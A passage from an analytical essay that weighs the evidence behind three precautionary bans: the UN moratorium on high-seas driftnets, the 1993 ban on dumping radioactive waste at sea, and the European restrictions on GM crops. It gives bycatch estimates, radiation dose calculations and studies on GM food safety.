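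Over the twelve years to 1990, these losses average 2.6% of the population a year at the low end and 11.9% at the high end. The American formula would allow 2% at most, and less for a depleted species. A population growing at its maximum rate of 4% a year could replace losses of 2.6%, but no dolphin population could replace losses of nearly 12%. The fishery's toll was therefore somewhere between barely sustainable and high enough to cause a rapid collapse. Mangel adds that the true depletion could exceed even the worst case that scientists had reported at a review in June 1991.

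He also points out that driftnets often killed large parts of a pod or family at once, which makes an average death rate misleading and the deaths easier to miss. Suppose a fleet kills 50 dolphins of a rare species each year and observers watch 4% of its nets. The chance that the observers see no deaths is about 13% if the dolphins die one at a time, but about 82% if they die in five groups of ten. A record of no observed deaths would then be weak evidence of safety, and a government that cited one would first have to show that its observers could have detected the harm. According to Mangel, nobody had yet addressed this question of statistical power.

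### Smaller and unknown effects

The evidence was weaker for most other animals. Many of the seabirds were shearwaters, and the two main species number in the tens of millions. Losing 305,000 birds a year would be about 1% of such a population, which might matter over time but does not suggest collapse. The Japanese logbooks of 1981 to 1992 did not separate shark species, so Fujinami, Kanaiwa and Kai, in *Estimation of annual catch for blue shark*, had to reconstruct the blue shark catches with a statistical model based on the observer data from 1990 and 1991.

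Large-mesh boats caught 33 to 37 times as many turtles per kilometre of net as squid boats did. Wetherall and colleagues estimated that all the North Pacific driftnet fleets together caught about 6,100 turtles in 1990 and killed at least 1,700, most of them loggerheads. Squid boats accounted for about 130 of these deaths. Some turtles swam off still wrapped in netting, and the number that died after release is unknown.

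As many as 2,000 to 3,000 female loggerheads were then nesting in Japan each year, so the loss of well over a thousand, mostly young, could have been serious. But nobody knew how many young turtles there were, and the team declined to say what the deaths meant for the population. They also cited an estimate that tuna longlines and bottom trawls, which the moratorium did not cover, killed 12,300 turtles a year in the North Pacific and the South China Sea.

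The squid themselves seem to have withstood the fishery. Between 1987 and 1990, when catches were high, fishing pressure was 0.8 to 1.2 times the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. On average, the number of squid alive at the end of the season was 42% of what it would have been without fishing, close to the usual management target of 40%. A ban to save the squid would have been a mistake, but overfishing of squid was not the main argument for the moratorium.

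### Did the ban outrun the science?

Burke, Freeberg and Miles (1994) argued in *United Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing* that the resolutions were procedurally flawed and set, in the words of their subtitle, "an unsustainable precedent" for managing fisheries. If states may close a fishery because nobody has proved it safe, they could close almost any fishery, since every kind of fishing gear catches something by accident.

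The timetable supports them. In 1989 the Assembly had agreed that fleets could keep using driftnets in any region that passed a test. The first full year of observation was 1990, and international agreements kept the American observers' data confidential until June 1991, when scientists met to review the results. Six months later the Assembly withdrew this exception, before anyone had completed the kind of analysis it had asked for.

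It is less clear whether more time would have helped. The main unknown was the number of living dolphins, which observers on fishing boats could not determine. Estimating it required sighting surveys across a large part of the North Pacific, and Mangel thought the enormous spread in the existing estimates would make sound analysis of any management plan difficult. At the rates calculated above, five more years of fishing while waiting for better data would have removed between about 12% and 45% of the remaining dolphins. Because they breed slowly, they would need decades to recover from the larger loss.

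Later population counts cannot easily settle the argument, because when estimates of abundance differ eightfold, even a doubling of the population could go unnoticed. South Pacific albacore also provides little evidence. Driftnetters left that ocean in 1991, ahead of the deadline, and regional scientists have since generally found that the stock is not overfished. That finding is equally consistent with the stock having been saved in time and with its never having been in great danger. The Assembly had described the end of driftnetting there as an "interim measure" until the states concerned agreed on how to manage the albacore, so it had not claimed that the stock was collapsing.

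Better evidence comes from the Indian Ocean, where large tuna driftnets remained in use. (A gillnet entangles fish by the gills, and a driftnet is a gillnet that floats free.) In *Cetacean bycatch in Indian Ocean tuna gillnet fisheries*, Anderson, Herrera and colleagues (2020) combined data from ten sampling programmes from Australia, Sri Lanka, India and Pakistan between 1981 and 2016, and applied the catch rates to the whole ocean. They estimate that tuna gillnets caught 4.1 million small cetaceans, mostly dolphins, between 1950 and 2018, with a peak of almost 100,000 a year in 2004 to 2006.

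Since then the annual dolphin catch has fallen by more than 15%, even though fishing effort has increased. Safer fishing could explain the decline, but so could a shortage of dolphins. Anderson and colleagues think that small cetaceans may be down to 13% of their numbers before the fishery began, though they offer their figures only as a guide to the likely scale of the problem. Mongabay-India's *Study suggests tuna gillnet fisheries deadly for dolphins but evidence unconvincing* (2020) stresses that the estimates rest on little data and many assumptions. Nine countries, led by Iran, Indonesia and India, probably account for 96% of the catch, but only three of them supplied samples.

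The Indian Ocean is an imperfect comparison for the North Pacific. It has different dolphins, its fleets use tuna nets rather than squid nets, and its fishery has lasted about seventy years, whereas the squid fishery lasted little more than ten. But the Indian Ocean fishery does show that driftnets can kill very large numbers of dolphins for decades without anyone properly measuring the effect. If the North Pacific fleets had been allowed to continue while research went on, the research might not have kept pace with the fishing. This weakens the case for waiting, though it is not direct evidence about the northern right whale dolphin.

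The moratorium covers only the high seas, so it does not apply to nets in coastal states' own waters. In the Indian Ocean, drift gillnets still took roughly 30% of the tuna catch thirty years after the ban, according to *Bycatch in Drift Gillnet Fisheries*.

### The fishers, the squid and narrower rules

Japan's driftnet industry had about 400 ships and 10,000 fishermen in 1991. Its squid association told the Los Angeles Times that a total ban would eliminate thousands of jobs and cost about $770 million a year, including losses at companies that process squid. The association was fighting the ban, and its figure doesn't account for squid that boats could catch in other ways, so it is best read as an upper limit.

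The main alternative to driftnetting was jigging, in which boats attract squid at night with bright lights and catch them on moving lines of hooks. Jigs catch few dolphins or birds. In August and September 1990, four Japanese vessels tried jigging for flying squid at 142 stations off Oregon and Washington, in a joint survey described by the National Marine Fisheries Service (1991). Jigging boats took over the North Pacific squid fishery after the ban, and Chinese vessels joined them in the mid-1990s. Consumers therefore still had some squid, but this did not help driftnet crews whose boats were not fitted for jigging.

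The industry's favourite milder alternative to a ban was to hang the nets deeper, so that diving birds could pass over the top. Hayase and Yatsu (1993), in *Preliminary report of a squid subsurface driftnet experiment in the north Pacific*, report a trial on six Japanese vessels in the summer of 1991, with some nets at the surface and others two metres down. The deeper nets caught significantly fewer shearwaters, but also significantly fewer squid. Catches of dolphins, fur seals and turtles did not differ significantly. Results varied widely from boat to boat, so depth may still have made a difference to these animals, but the trial gave governments no reason to expect that deeper nets would save dolphins.

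A ban on large-mesh nets alone would have prevented more than 90% of the recorded turtle deaths but none of the dolphin deaths in the squid nets. A permanent limit on fishing would have helped the dolphins more, and the Assembly had already ordered a 50% cut as a step towards the full ban. Halving the dolphin losses would have brought them down to about 1.3% a year at the low end of the range, which the species could probably have survived, and to about 6% at the high end, which it could not. A limit might therefore have been enough, but nobody could have known that without a better count of the dolphins. Mangel found no apparent conservation measure that would have solved the problem, and thought the way the fleets operated made mass kills unavoidable under any plan.

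### Scoring the moratorium

Independent observers saw the nets kill large numbers of dolphins, seabirds, sharks and turtles, and the industry disputed only how much the deaths mattered.

Driftnets probably did great harm to the northern right whale dolphin, whose losses were at or beyond what the species could replace, even on the more optimistic estimate. The evidence is too thin to say whether they did the same to loggerhead turtles and blue sharks. The squid were in no evident danger.

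The ban suited the problem reasonably well on the high seas. No tested change to the nets protected dolphins, and a cap on fishing would have been risky because the size of the dolphin population was unknown. The ban may still have gone slightly further than necessary in some waters, and it did not cover nets in coastal waters.

The cost fell heavily on a few fishing ports and was small for everyone else. Even if the industry's figure of $770 million were accurate, it would come to about $44,000 a year for each whale or dolphin in the scaled-up catch of 1990. That amount would also cover the birds, sharks and turtles, and fishers must have recovered part of it by jigging.

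The moratorium counts as *vindicated*, though much less securely than the Montreal Protocol. The verdict rests on a wide range of estimates for one species, with some support from a different ocean. No later measurement confirmed the threat to dolphins as aircraft measurements confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. A good count showing that the dolphins had been plentiful all along would change the verdict to *overbroad*.

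## Radioactive waste at sea: the ban of 1993 and its 25-year review

Two expert panels had spent years studying the dumping of radioactive waste at sea before governments banned it, and neither had shown that it did serious harm. Governments had stopped high-seas driftnetting, by contrast, before they had the data they had asked for.

Thirteen countries put radioactive waste into the sea between 1946 and 1993. The London Convention of 1972, a treaty on dumping at sea, banned the dumping of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material from spent reactor fuel. Countries could still dump less radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and equipment, if they issued a special permit. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994) describes growing pressure for tighter limits, especially from smaller countries that did no dumping. In 1983 the parties voted for a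 voluntary moratorium on all dumping of radioactive waste while independent experts reviewed its safety.

The experts reported in 1985 that they saw "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating sea dumping differently from other disposal methods. The parties agreed that the report had proved neither that the dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless. They extended the moratorium, and in 1986 they set up an intergovernmental panel to consider politics, law and economics as well as science. The panel finished in the summer of 1993 without a consensus, and governments on opposite sides cited its report to support their positions. In October Russia illicitly dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan, which inflamed the debate. On 12 November a majority voted to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste from 20 February 1994.

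### What lies on the seabed

A becquerel, the unit of radioactivity, is one atomic nucleus decaying each second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels. Sjoblom and Linsley of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, compiled the reported totals.

| Ocean | Reactors, with or without fuel (PBq) | Low-level waste (PBq) | Total (PBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
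| Arctic | 88.8 | 1.4 | 90.2 |
| Atlantic | 1.0 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| Pacific | less than 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Nearly all the Arctic radioactivity comes from six submarine reactors and part of an icebreaker's reactor, which the Soviet Union sank in the Kara Sea with damaged fuel. It did most of this before 1972 but sank one submarine with two fuelled reactors in 1981, five years after joining the Convention. It chose shallower water than the IAEA recommended and did not tell the other parties.

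Eight European countries dropped packaged low-level waste in the north-east Atlantic, mostly to depths of 3,000 to 5,000 metres. Britain accounted for about four-fifths of the radioactivity. *Historic Dumping of Low-Level Radioactive Waste in the North-East Atlantic*, a fact sheet from OSPAR, the commission that protects those waters, puts the total at 42.4 PBq in more than 150,000 tonnes of material. Before 1970 some of the waste went into much shallower water, including the English Channel and the Irish Sea.

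Because the Convention already prohibited the dumping of spent fuel, the 1993 ban extended the prohibition only to less radioactive waste. The Atlantic sites are therefore a better test of whether the ban was necessary than the Arctic sites, where a government ignored the existing rules.

### How scientists estimate a dose

Scientists calculate in steps how much radiation a person in Lisbon who eats fish receives from waste drums on the Atlantic floor. They cannot measure it because it is far too small to distinguish from natural radiation.

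1. **Inventory.** They list the radioactive substances in the waste and how quickly each decays. Half of any amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen, is gone in about 12 years. Caesium-137 takes 30 years and plutonium-239 about 24,000.
2. **Leakage.** They estimate how fast the containers corrode and the contents dissolve.
3. **Dispersal.** A model of ocean currents and sediments estimates where the material goes. Tritium and caesium travel with the water, while much of the plutonium sticks to particles and settles.
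4. **Uptake.** They multiply the concentration in seawater by a factor for each kind of seafood. A kilogram of fish holds roughly 100 times as much caesium as a litre of the water around it.
5. **Intake and dose.** They choose the people likely to receive the most, such as heavy seafood eaters, and convert what those people swallow into sieverts, a unit that reflects the damage radiation does to the body. The usual subdivisions are the millisievert (mSv) and the microsievert (μSv), a thousandth and a millionth of a sievert.

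For a rough sense of scale, suppose that all 26.1 PBq of the Atlantic waste that OSPAR classes as beta emitters were caesium-137, and that it all escaped at once and mixed evenly through the North Atlantic's volume of about 150 million cubic kilometres.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Added caesium in seawater | 0.17 becquerels per cubic metre |
| Added caesium in fish | 0.017 becquerels per kilogram |
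| Intake of someone eating 100 kg of fish a year | 1.7 becquerels |
| Dose | about 0.02 μSv a year |

The calculation assumes even mixing, but concentrations would be higher near the dumpsite. It also ignores radioactive decay and the decades over which real drums leak, both of which would lower concentrations. Plutonium and similar elements are left out too, and although they make up less than 2% of the radioactivity, they do more damage per becquerel. Still, the calculation shows how the ocean dilutes even a very large inventory to a tiny addition.

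Radiation protection rules assume that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. At the usual estimate of about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of 0.02 μSv carries a risk of one in a billion. Under this assumption, the experts of 1985 could at best have shown that the risk from dumping was very small. The parties complained that the experts had not proved dumping harmless, but no result could have proved that.

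### What the assessments found

A surveillance programme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, studied the north-east Atlantic sites from 1981 to 1995. According to OSPAR, its final report found no evidence of environmental harm and calculated public doses at 0.002% of the recommended limit. That limit is 1 mSv a year, so the dose is about 0.02 μSv a year. Later expeditions have detected some leakage, at levels OSPAR describes as not radiologically significant.

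The IAEA set up an international project to examine the Soviet waste in the Arctic. It estimated that typical population groups would receive less than 1 μSv a year. A hypothetical group of soldiers patrolling the shores of the fjords where the waste lies could receive up to 4 mSv from contaminated sediment and sea spray. The project found no radiological case for recovering the reactors, but it advised keeping controls on the use of those shores.

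People worldwide receive an average of about 2.4 mSv of radiation a year from rocks, food, air and outer space. The last column shows how long an average person takes to receive each dose from these natural sources.

| Exposure | Annual dose | Time to receive it from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic drums | about 0.02 μSv | 4 minutes |
| Arctic waste, typical groups | under 1 μSv | under 4 hours |
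| Recommended limit for the public | 1 mSv | 5 months |
| Arctic waste, hypothetical shore patrol | up to 4 mSv | 20 months |

The estimated dose for the shore patrol is about four times the public limit, so the Arctic waste could pose a risk to people who spent time near it. It did not threaten Arctic fisheries. Joint Norwegian and Russian expeditions in the early 1990s also found that high contamination on the seabed was local. In Stepovogo Bay, where the submarine dumped in 1981 lies, sediment beside waste containers held far more caesium-137 and cobalt-60 than sediment elsewhere, a clear sign of leakage. Overall levels in the fjords were close to those in the open Kara Sea.

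The Atlantic estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but the true dose would have to be 50,000 times higher than estimated to reach the public limit. The estimate also depends little on how well the drums have lasted, since the rough calculation above assumes that everything in them has already escaped. Errors in the estimated dose to people are therefore unlikely to change the conclusion.

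The evidence is weaker for animals living on or beside the drums, where dilution offers little protection. Governments were slow to give them a place in the rules. The Convention still lets countries dump materials such as harbour mud if their radioactivity is low enough, and the parties revised the guidelines for deciding this in 2015. According to IMO's *Revised guidance on de minimis concept for radioactive waste adopted* (2015), the new version covers effects on marine animals and plants as well as doses to people. (IMO, the International Maritime Organization, is the UN agency that hosts the treaty.)

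### The treaty's own audit

The parties included a scientific review in the 1993 ban. Paragraph 12 of the new annex, printed in the London Convention's *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine* (1993), gives them 25 years to complete a study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste. They must then review the place of the waste studied on the list of prohibited substances, and repeat the study and review every 25 years. Neither the driftnet resolution nor the whaling moratorium has a recurring review of this kind.

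The clause favours keeping the ban. The ban does not lapse if the study finds little harm, or if nobody completes the study. To lift it, the parties would have to amend the annex, which takes a two-thirds majority. They may also take into account "such other factors" as they consider appropriate, so they can keep the ban on political or ethical grounds whatever the science shows. The review does not cover high-level waste.

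The phrase about other factors also eased a conflict with Article XV of the Convention, which requires changes to the annexes to rest on scientific or technical considerations. Sjoblom and Linsley write that none of the technical evidence put to the intergovernmental panel in seven years pointed to a significant radiological impact from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. Both had a stake in this finding, since the IAEA had written the recommendations for proper dumping. But the resolution that adopted the ban did not claim that dumping had caused harm either. It cited an earlier decision to take a "precautionary approach" and a call for a ban from the 1992 Rio conference.

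The first study was due by February 2019. The parties to the Convention carried it out jointly with those of the 1996 London Protocol, a stricter successor treaty. They reviewed completed studies and did not commission new measurements at the dumpsites. This was a cheap way to meet the requirement, but it could not reveal harm that earlier studies had not looked for, and OSPAR counts only a limited number of expeditions to the Atlantic sites after 1995.

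The technical evidence that Sjoblom and Linsley describe was already fairly reassuring when governments voted in 1993, and it changed little over the next two decades. The ban was therefore not based on an alarming finding that later research overturned.

In September 2016 the parties agreed that they had met the review requirement and confirmed that the ban would stay. IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016) gives the reason as "ongoing protection of the marine environment for future generations". The result was never in much doubt, since IMO had reported a year earlier, during the review, that no party had shown any interest in allowing dumping to resume.

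Reviews like this can correct a mistake only if someone wants it corrected. By 2016 the countries that used to dump waste had made other arrangements, and a government that proposed to resume dumping would have saved only a modest amount of money and faced an outcry at home. The second review is due by 2044.

### The barrel surveys of 2025 and 2026

A French-led project, NODSSUM, has since gone back to two of the main Atlantic dumpsites. Before it began, CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reported that scientists did not know how the barrels were distributed, what condition they were in or how much radioactivity they still held. The barrels were designed to last about 25 years, and that time had long passed.

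Some of this could be calculated from the old records. Even if all 15.6 PBq of tritium had gone into the sea in 1982, radioactive decay would have left only about 1.3 PBq by 2026. More than a third of the caesium-137 from that year would remain, and nearly all the plutonium-239. But these calculations could not show how much was still inside the barrels.

The first expedition sailed in June and July 2025. A robot submarine made 16 dives and mapped the seabed with sonar that can resolve objects 5 centimetres across. The barrels lie in lines along the routes of the ships that dropped them. Subatech, one of the participating laboratories, puts the number located at 3,355 in *NODSSUM* (2026). *Radioécologie terrestre et océanique une thématique en développement* (2026), a set of slides from another laboratory, LPCA, gives 3,647. Either figure is less than 2% of the more than 200,000 barrels in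 the area, and the survey covered about 1.5% of the two dumpsites.

The team took 345 sediment samples at 23 places, filtered 5,000 litres of water and caught 17 fish and 17 shrimp-like crustaceans. First checks revealed no anomalies that mattered for radiation protection, according to IN2P3's *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic*. According to the LPCA slides, however, the team found signs of contamination across the area, including americium-241, although it sampled some distance from the barrels. Fallout from nuclear weapons tests also contains americium-241, so identifying its source requires comparing it with other elements, such as the different forms of plutonium.

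In May and June 2026, scientists inspected the barrels from a crewed submersible, the *Nautile*, which made 20 dives to more than 4,700 metres. CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* (2026) reports that several barrels had badly deteriorated and that some had leaked their contents. Radioactivity near the barrels was higher than scientists expected for the area, but low enough for them to handle the samples without major precautions. Subatech, describing the same expedition, says that it has detected "no significant environmental contamination" so far, and that fish, anemones and crustaceans have settled on the drums.

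These accounts are compatible, because a reading can be well above the natural level of the deep sea and still be too low to hurt anyone. The designers of the original plan expected the barrels to leak, so leaks do not show that it failed. They wanted the containers to reach the bottom intact, hold the waste for a few years while the short-lived substances decayed, and then release the rest slowly. Animals living on the drums are weak evidence of safety, since hard surfaces are scarce on a muddy seabed and attract animals whether or not they are contaminated.

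The laboratory results are not yet available, and they will matter mainly for deep-sea life. They will also be hard to compare with earlier surveys because, according to the LPCA slides, nobody has archived sediment from those surveys and much of the old data is unusable. Scientists can therefore recheck little of the monitoring that supported the reassuring conclusion of 1995.

### Reasons other than dose

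If the dose was so small, governments needed other reasons to make the ban permanent. They had several, of uneven quality.

One reason for a ban was that dumping might grow. Before the 1983 moratorium, Japan, which had dumped waste in the Pacific until 1969, announced plans to dump low-level waste again, and the United States considered resuming too. Finn (1983) cites an estimate that American nuclear activities would produce 8 million cubic metres of such waste by 2000. If a cubic metre weighs about a tonne, that is more than fifty times what the Europeans dumped in the north-east Atlantic in 33 years. But if it were equally radioactive per tonne and went to similar depths, the annual dose would rise only to about 1 μSv, or 0.1% of the limit, so volume alone was a weak reason for a ban. A stronger reason was that routine dumping of low-level waste would make it easier to dump more dangerous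 kinds. Finn thought that spent fuel or high-level waste might one day end up in the ocean too, and the 1993 meeting also suspended disposal in repositories under the seabed.

The lack of consent was a better argument for the ban. The countries that dumped the waste got the electricity or weapons, while everyone who used the sea shared the risk. A Pacific island state that had never agreed to the dumping and got nothing in return could reasonably object even if the risk was tiny, so a better dose calculation could not answer its objection. Regional treaties had already prohibited the practice in the Baltic, the Mediterranean and parts of the South Pacific.

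One objection to dumping is that other countries did not consent to it, but governments did not apply this objection consistently. The ban covers waste that ships drop, but not authorised discharges from the coast. The British reprocessing plant at Sellafield has released roughly 40 PBq of caesium-137 through a pipeline into the Irish Sea. That is more radioactivity than in all the beta-emitting waste at the north-east Atlantic dumpsites, and it went into shallow water much closer to people. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the pipeline than to dumping.

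Secrecy was another argument against dumping. After the Soviet Union broke up, it became clear that the country had disposed of reactors at sea for years without telling the other parties to the treaty. A complete ban is easier to police than a permit system, because inspectors do not have to determine how radioactive a cargo is. But the Soviet Union had already broken a clear prohibition in 1981 and might not have obeyed a wider one. Russia declined to accept the 1993 amendment, though it promised to keep trying to protect the sea from pollution. Its dumping in the Pacific in 1992 and 1993 strongly influenced the final debate, but came to about a hundred-thousandth of the radioactivity that all countries had dumped since 1946.

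Public opinion mattered at least as much as any of these arguments. Greenpeace's *1993* (2011) describes the ban as the high point of a campaign that started in 1978, and says that nuclear waste remains hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. That is true of some of the waste dumped in the Atlantic, but more than a third of the radioactivity was tritium, most of which has already decayed.

### What the land alternative cost

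Under the ban, waste that would have been dumped at sea had to stay on land. This made little difference to most countries, because they had dumped only small quantities occasionally. It mattered more to countries that dumped regularly, above all Britain, which had to store or bury more waste at home. Land sites need guards, monitoring and neighbours willing to accept them, and Britain still had no deep repository for its more active waste four decades after the moratorium.

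The extra expense of land disposal is hard to isolate, because these countries needed land sites anyway for waste that was too radioactive to dump. An invented figure can suggest the order of magnitude. If land disposal had cost $5,000 a tonne more than dumping, the 150,000 tonnes in the north-east Atlantic would have cost an extra $750 million over 33 years. That is about $23 million a year shared among eight countries, a small item in the budget of a nuclear industry.

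Land disposal also carries risks. Workers must handle the waste, and if a repository leaks into groundwater, there is much less water to dilute the waste than in the Atlantic. But engineers can inspect a store on land, repair it and, if necessary, remove the waste, which is hardly practical with 200,000 corroding drums at a depth of nearly 5 kilometres.

### Scoring the ban

The reactors and waste that the Soviet Union sank in shallow fjords were a real hazard. The packaged low-level waste in the deep Atlantic has been decaying for more than forty years, and modelling and occasional sampling have found no sign of harm to people. Effects on animals next to the drums remain possible.

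Waste dumped at sea has not exposed people to large doses of radiation. Even the Arctic waste gives typical populations less than 1 μSv a year, and the highest estimated dose is for a hypothetical patrol on a remote shore.

The ban was poorly suited to reducing radiation doses, if that was its purpose. The Convention already prohibited the dumping of high-level waste, the most dangerous kind, and the ban did not cover coastal discharges. The ban was much better suited to stopping some countries from using a shared ocean without the consent of the rest.

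The cost was probably modest, and it fell mainly on countries with nuclear industries that could afford it.

The ban is classed as *overbroad*. Rules were needed to stop the dumping of reactors in fjords and liquid waste near coasts, but the ban also covered deep-sea disposal that later evidence indicates is manageable. Judged only on what the 1993 amendment added for packaged low-level waste, the ban is close to a false positive. Pending analyses of sediment and animals collected beside the barrels could still show that this part of the ban was better justified.

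## Genetically modified crops: the European moratorium and the Cartagena Protocol

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. Farmers began growing them on a large scale in 1996, and almost all the early ones were insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. The insect-resistant ones, called Bt crops, produce a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray the whole field.

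As with dumping radioactive waste at sea, governments restricted GM crops even though their scientific advisers had found little to worry about. But many farmers wanted GM crops, so a mistaken restriction could do much more harm.

### A moratorium, a treaty and national bans

There was no single European or global ban on GM crops, though people often speak of one. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM products from late 1998 to 2004. In 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that lets countries refuse GM imports but bans nothing itself. Some countries, such as Kenya, imposed their own bans.

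The European moratorium was an unwritten decision that governments took within the EU's institutions, so it counts as a precautionary treaty only loosely. Under the rules of the time, one member state assessed a company's application, and if other governments objected, all of them voted. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to stop a proposal. Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the new rules took effect.

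Trust in official reassurance was low. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after telling the public for years that beef was safe. In May 1999, a month before the five governments' announcement, John Losey and colleagues reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize had killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in a laboratory.

The Cartagena Protocol covers living modified organisms, such as seeds and whole grain, but not flour or oil. The Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) sets out the procedure for a first shipment of seed. The exporter notifies the importing country, which has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to make a decision based on a risk assessment. The exporter may not treat the importing country's silence as consent.

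Article 10.6 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* contains the precautionary rule. Under this rule, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11.8 applies the same rule to grain for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. Neither article requires a Party to refuse an import.

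The two articles are also looser than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the Protocol cites as its basis. Article 10.6 requires only "potential adverse effects", not serious or irreversible ones, and does not mention cost. A government can therefore refuse a crop over a small suspected harm without considering what its farmers would lose. But many members have accepted GM crops, including Brazil, India and South Africa, which all grow them. The United States, the largest grower, has never joined the Protocol.

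Kenya's cabinet banned imports of GM food in November 2012, citing a French study of rats, and lifted the ban in October 2022 during a severe drought. In Europe, a 2015 law lets each member state ban the growing of GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so.

### What the trade ruling decided

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that there was a moratorium. The WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in the approval of 24 of the 27 products at issue (WTO, 2006). It also ruled against member states' bans on products the EU had already approved, because the states had not based the bans on proper risk assessments. It rejected the other claims.

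The panel stated that it had not examined whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU may require approval before they are sold, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006). Supporters of GM crops nevertheless sometimes cite the ruling as proof of safety. The Oakland Institute, a campaign group, concluded in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that countries kept the right to set strict rules, including bans on particular products.

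The ruling narrowed the use of precaution in trade law. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. The EU's own committees had already assessed the products its member states banned, so the panel found this exception did not apply. Under this reading, a government that disagrees with a completed assessment cannot cite uncertainty to justify a restriction. The panel also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

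### Is the food safe?

Opponents feared that GM food might be toxic, or that a new protein might cause allergies. The best-known evidence for toxicity is the study that prompted Kenya's ban. In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats that ate a herbicide-tolerant maize, or drank water containing the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, developed more tumours and died earlier than other rats. They had followed 200 rats for two years in groups of ten, with nine treated groups and one control group for each sex.

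The rats came from a strain that often develops tumours in old age, and with such small groups, chance alone can produce alarming results. If half of these rats would get tumours on any diet, a group of ten would have eight or more rats with tumours about 5.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of nine treated groups would have that many is 1 − 0.945⁹, or about 40%. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. Another journal republished the paper in 2014.

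The EU then paid for a better test, a project called G-TwYST. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues fed rats the same variety of maize for two years, in groups of 50 males and 50 females, with maize making up as much as a third of the diet. In 2019 they reported finding no harmful effects. Researchers in an earlier EU project, GRACE, had found none in rats that ate Bt maize for up to a year.

The broadest review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, kidney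 disease, coeliac disease or food allergies that GM food would explain. Such a comparison would reveal a large effect but could easily miss a small one, because diets and medical practice also differ between the two continents.

The fear of allergies had a sounder basis. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Tests published in 1996 showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the new protein, and the company abandoned the soybean. StarLink was a Bt maize that American regulators had approved only for animals because they could not rule out an allergy risk. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested the blood of 17 people who reported reactions and found no sign that the maize protein had caused them. The Brazil nut case shows that a GM food can be dangerous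 and that testing each product can catch the danger. StarLink shows that regulators could not keep animal feed out of human food. These are good reasons to regulate GM crops, but they don't justify refusing to approve products that have passed the tests.

### Gene flow, butterflies and weeds

Genes from GM crops spread. Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape grows wild along roads in North Dakota, and a GM grass escaped from field trials in Oregon. The National Academies found no case in which a gene moving from a GM crop into a wild relative had damaged the environment. Farmers who sell their harvest as GM-free can still lose money when pollen or seed arrives from a neighbour's GM crop.

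Bt crops have done little harm to insects other than pests. Losey and colleagues had found that 44% of caterpillars fed leaves dusted with Bt pollen died within four days, but they had not measured how much pollen caterpillars meet outdoors. Field studies published in 2001 found that they usually met too little to matter. One early type of Bt maize had much more toxic pollen, but companies soon withdrew it. In 2007 Michelle Marvier and colleagues combined 42 field experiments and found more non-target insects and other invertebrates in Bt fields than in conventional fields sprayed with insecticide, but fewer than in unsprayed conventional fields.

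Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record. When farmers spray glyphosate year after year, the few weeds that survive it multiply. Researchers have found resistant populations in more than 50 weed species worldwide. Some evolved in orchards and other places without GM crops, but spraying on GM soybean, cotton and maize in the United States made the problem much worse. Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that herbicide-tolerant crops had raised American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms over 16 years, while Bt crops had cut insecticide use by 56 million. Weight is a crude measure of harm, though, because glyphosate is less toxic than several of the herbicides it replaced.

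Efficient weed control also removes plants that wildlife needs. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which used to be common in the maize and soybean fields of the American Midwest. In 2013, John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the region lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, as farmers adopted glyphosate-tolerant crops, and that its monarch production fell by 81%. GM crops may therefore have harmed monarchs through weedkiller rather than pollen. The size of the effect is disputed. In 2019, J. H. Boyle and colleagues argued from museum specimens that both milkweed and monarchs had been declining since about 1950, long before GM crops.

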